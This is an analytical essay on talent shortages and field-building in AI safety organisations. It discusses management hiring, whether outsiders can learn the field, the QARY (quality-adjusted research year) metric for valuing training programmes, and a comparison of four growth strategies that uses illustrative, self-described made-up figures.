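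The shortage may depend more on how fast organisations are growing than on who trains people. In the 31 interviews behind *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, published in 2024, organisations with fewer than ten staff mostly wanted people to run experiments, while those with 10 to 30 staff also wanted managers and communicators. If a dozen nonprofits grow past ten staff in the same year, they will all start looking for managers, even if the training programmes haven't changed.

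A large funder could test the claim by asking each grantee how long its last management vacancy stayed empty, who filled it, and whether the organisation put off hiring researchers in the meantime. The claim is right if most waited six months and then promoted a reluctant researcher, but the problem is smaller than critics think if most found someone suitable within a few weeks. One small research organisation had filled its latest operations vacancy through a referral and no longer considered such hiring one of its main difficulties.

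### Whether outsiders can learn the field

Hiring experienced managers from other fields would be the quickest way to fill these jobs if they could learn enough about AI safety in a few weeks. Some employers think they can, and one manager hired this way soon made a large difference to an organisation's work with outside institutions.

The former head of a small AI safety group doubted this, and thought that newcomers could learn a summary of the field's disagreements and mistake it for understanding. An employer would then have to keep such a person out of strategic decisions, which limits her promotion, or wait for a candidate who understands the disagreements. The choice hardly matters when hiring an accountant, who may be happy to stay one, but it matters a great deal when hiring a deputy director. Once she is in the field, another organisation may also hire her for a job she isn't suited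 to.

The employers disagreed about what research managers need. One thought a strong project manager with no research background would struggle, while another thought experience managing people mattered more.

Commenters similarly disputed the review's claim that there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, apart from organisers in effective altruism, which they found astonishing. They pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental group more than 130 years old with chapters across the country, and to labour, religious and voter registration movements, which employ thousands of organisers. The author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they share no professional community and rarely have "field-building" in their job titles.

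The critics have the stronger argument here, because a recruiter can search for "chapter organiser" or "membership director" instead. But someone who has built 50 local chapters, though she probably knows more about recruiting and keeping volunteers than anyone in AI safety, won't know whether the field needs more security experts or more policy staff, which a field-builder often has to decide. An organisation could hire her to expand a network of university groups and have a colleague decide what to teach.

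Some employers seem to reject outsiders for poor reasons. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former officials were too rigid for AI safety. But public health officials often have to act quickly on poor information, which is good preparation for the field. The article draws on interviews with 18 experienced people trying to move into AI safety. One had spent about 15 years in senior digital product jobs and found that organisations couldn't say how they would use those skills. Seven of the 18 no longer felt able to keep trying, and five had started building something of their own.

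Most of these people came forward after reading an earlier article about the field's hiring problems, so they were probably more frustrated than average. This article also doesn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. It is good evidence that able people are giving up, but it can't show how many of them would have done the work well.

The field could test how quickly experienced outsiders learn its jobs by giving more of them a trial. One interviewee recommended copying the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship, which used a single assessment that every federal agency recognised and then gave successful candidates two years of paid work. AI safety organisations could share an assessment and offer ten experienced outsiders six-month paid placements. After six weeks, and again after six months, each could work through 20 decisions that a senior colleague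 had already made, such as which applicants to admit to a programme. If, after six weeks, the outsiders agree with the senior colleague about as often as other insiders do, that would suggest outsiders can learn that job quickly.

*How much technical talent is there?* also compares consultants with AI agents in its work trial. The field has little reason to spend months retraining engineers if an agent already does the same work just as well.

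### Measuring a programme in research years

A programme can report how many people it trained and how many got jobs, but neither number shows how much work it added or used up. The Center for AI Safety's answer is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. As *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines it, one QARY is 2,000 hours of work:

- by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity;
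- on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool AI models;
- done now, by someone who stays in the AI profession.

Work counts for more when the researcher is better or the topic is more relevant, and for less when the researcher may leave. A professor's year counts as ten years of a scientist's work, and a doctoral student's year counts as a tenth of a scientist's year. Work also counts for 20% less with each year of delay, so one year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now.

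The center's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, with a career that starts in two years and lasts another 58. Because of the programme, those who do would work on adversarial robustness instead of something with little bearing on safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The ten students together add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

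This first version treats research in 2080 as equal to research today. If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, the 58 years are worth only about 2.9 years of research today, and the whole programme adds 0.57 QARYs.

It also doesn't include mentors. At MATS in 2023–24, the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, or about 20 hours over ten weeks. Few mentors had time to spare, since 95% said that another fellow would have slowed their own projects. Ten students who got the same attention would take 200 hours of mentors' time, or a tenth of a research year. If the mentors are five times as productive as an average scientist, that time is worth half a QARY.

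Finally, some participants would have done useful work anyway. When MATS asked its fellows how they would otherwise have spent the winter, 24% expected to do alignment research alone and 13% with another mentor. If that 37% would have had the same careers without the programme, their careers shouldn't be counted as part of its impact.

| Step | QARYs added by ten students |
|---|---|
| Whole careers, with no discount for delay | 11.6 |
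| After a 20% discount for each year of delay | 0.57 |
| After removing the 37% who would have done it anyway | 0.36 |
| After subtracting the time of average mentors | 0.26 |
| After subtracting the time of mentors five times as productive | −0.14 |

With the best mentors, the programme does harm. But if the students had a 20% chance of becoming researchers instead of 2%, it would add about 3.1 QARYs even with those mentors. Excellent researchers should therefore mentor people who are close to starting a career, and programmes for beginners should rely on books, teaching assistants and recent alumni. MATS already saves some of its mentors' time. *What I like about MATS and research management* says that, by default, a mentor and fellow meet for 30 minutes a week to discuss research, and a research manager helps with almost everything else.

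The total should also include applicants' time. If 500 people each spend four hours applying, they use 2,000 hours. At the rate for doctoral students, that is another tenth of a QARY, as much as the average mentors' time.

In the center's fuller models, cheap programmes come out highest. Research stipends for undergraduates produce an estimated 340 QARYs per $1 million and a university student group 140, compared with 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, a $9 million programme for high school students. Funding a very talented scientist directly produces 170. Most of the inputs were quick guesses, and changing them can change the ranking. The student group comes first if research loses value very quickly the later it is done, and joint last if it loses almost none.

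QARYs also count only research. A head of operations who lets a nonprofit employ two more researchers for three years scores zero, although she has made six years of research possible. A funder who used QARYs to compare programmes for generalists with programmes for researchers would always choose the researchers. The funder should also count the research that a manager makes possible, minus what those researchers would have done elsewhere.

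### Four ways to grow

The field can train more juniors, recruit more senior people from outside, hire more generalists or back more founders. Each option uses the time of senior people already in the field, so comparing them fairly means giving each the same number of hours. The next table assumes that a senior person works 2,000 hours a year, and it gives each option 2,400 hours, or 1.2 years of one person's work. All the rates in the table are made up.

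| Strategy | What 2,400 senior hours buy | Senior hours gained by end of year 3 | By end of year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 12 people at 200 hours each; 3 become senior after three years | 0 | 12,000 |
| Senior recruits | 8 people at 300 hours each; 4 work out after a year | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Generalists | 10 research managers at 240 hours each; 5 win researchers' trust after a year | 10,080 | 20,160 |
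| Founders | 4 outsiders at 600 hours each; 1 builds a lasting organisation after two years | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The figures for juniors follow the earlier supervision example. The figures for research managers assume that each trusted manager frees 864 senior hours a year and each of the others frees 144. The founders' row counts only the successful founder's own time, though the people she employs might be the main benefit. But they would also need supervisors, whom she would have to find in the same small pool.

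Senior recruits do best if at least about a third of them succeed. Below that, research managers do better, and if fewer than a fifth succeed, juniors also do better by year five. How long senior recruits take to learn matters just as much. If they need three years instead of one, they add no hours by year three and 16,000 by year five, fewer than the research managers. Salaries change the comparison less. Eight senior recruits at $250,000 would cost $2 million a year, ten research managers at $150,000 would cost $1.5 million, and 12 juniors at $120,000 would cost about the same as the managers.

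Recruiting founders looks much less worthwhile if they come from within the field. If four senior safety researchers each spend two years on a new organisation, they give up 16,000 hours in total. If one of them succeeds, that founder returns only 6,000 hours by year five.

A bad research manager hire is easy to detect within about three months. In the earlier example, ten juniors took 40 hours of senior time a week, and a good manager reduced that to 22. Senior staff can record the hours they spend on juniors for a week before the manager starts and again three months later. If the total is still near 40, the manager has added meetings without taking over any work.

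If a senior recruit is a poor choice, this usually becomes clear within six months to a year. The warning sign is that colleagues still make her decisions for her, or that she avoids making any. A funder should also check where the successful recruits came from. If six out of eight used to work at other safety organisations, the field has gained only two people, though it may have paid to recruit all eight.

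It can take two years to be sure whether recruiting a founder was a good decision. New organisations may duplicate each other's work, as one person trying to enter the field feared, or compete to hire the same few heads of operations. If four organisations have each spent six months looking for a head of operations, a funder should consider merging two of them before backing a fifth.

Mistakes in training juniors take the longest to show, so training is the easiest option to overdo. The real test is how many trainees supervise others after three years. A programme that starts with 100 fellows and doubles its intake every year will have admitted 700 before it learns whether the first 100 can supervise anyone. Earlier warning signs are more fellows going on to a second fellowship, more of them without a job after six months, and less mentoring time for each. Programmes often collect too little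 follow-up data to show any of this. MATS, for example, had answers from 18 people five months after a 2024 extension programme.
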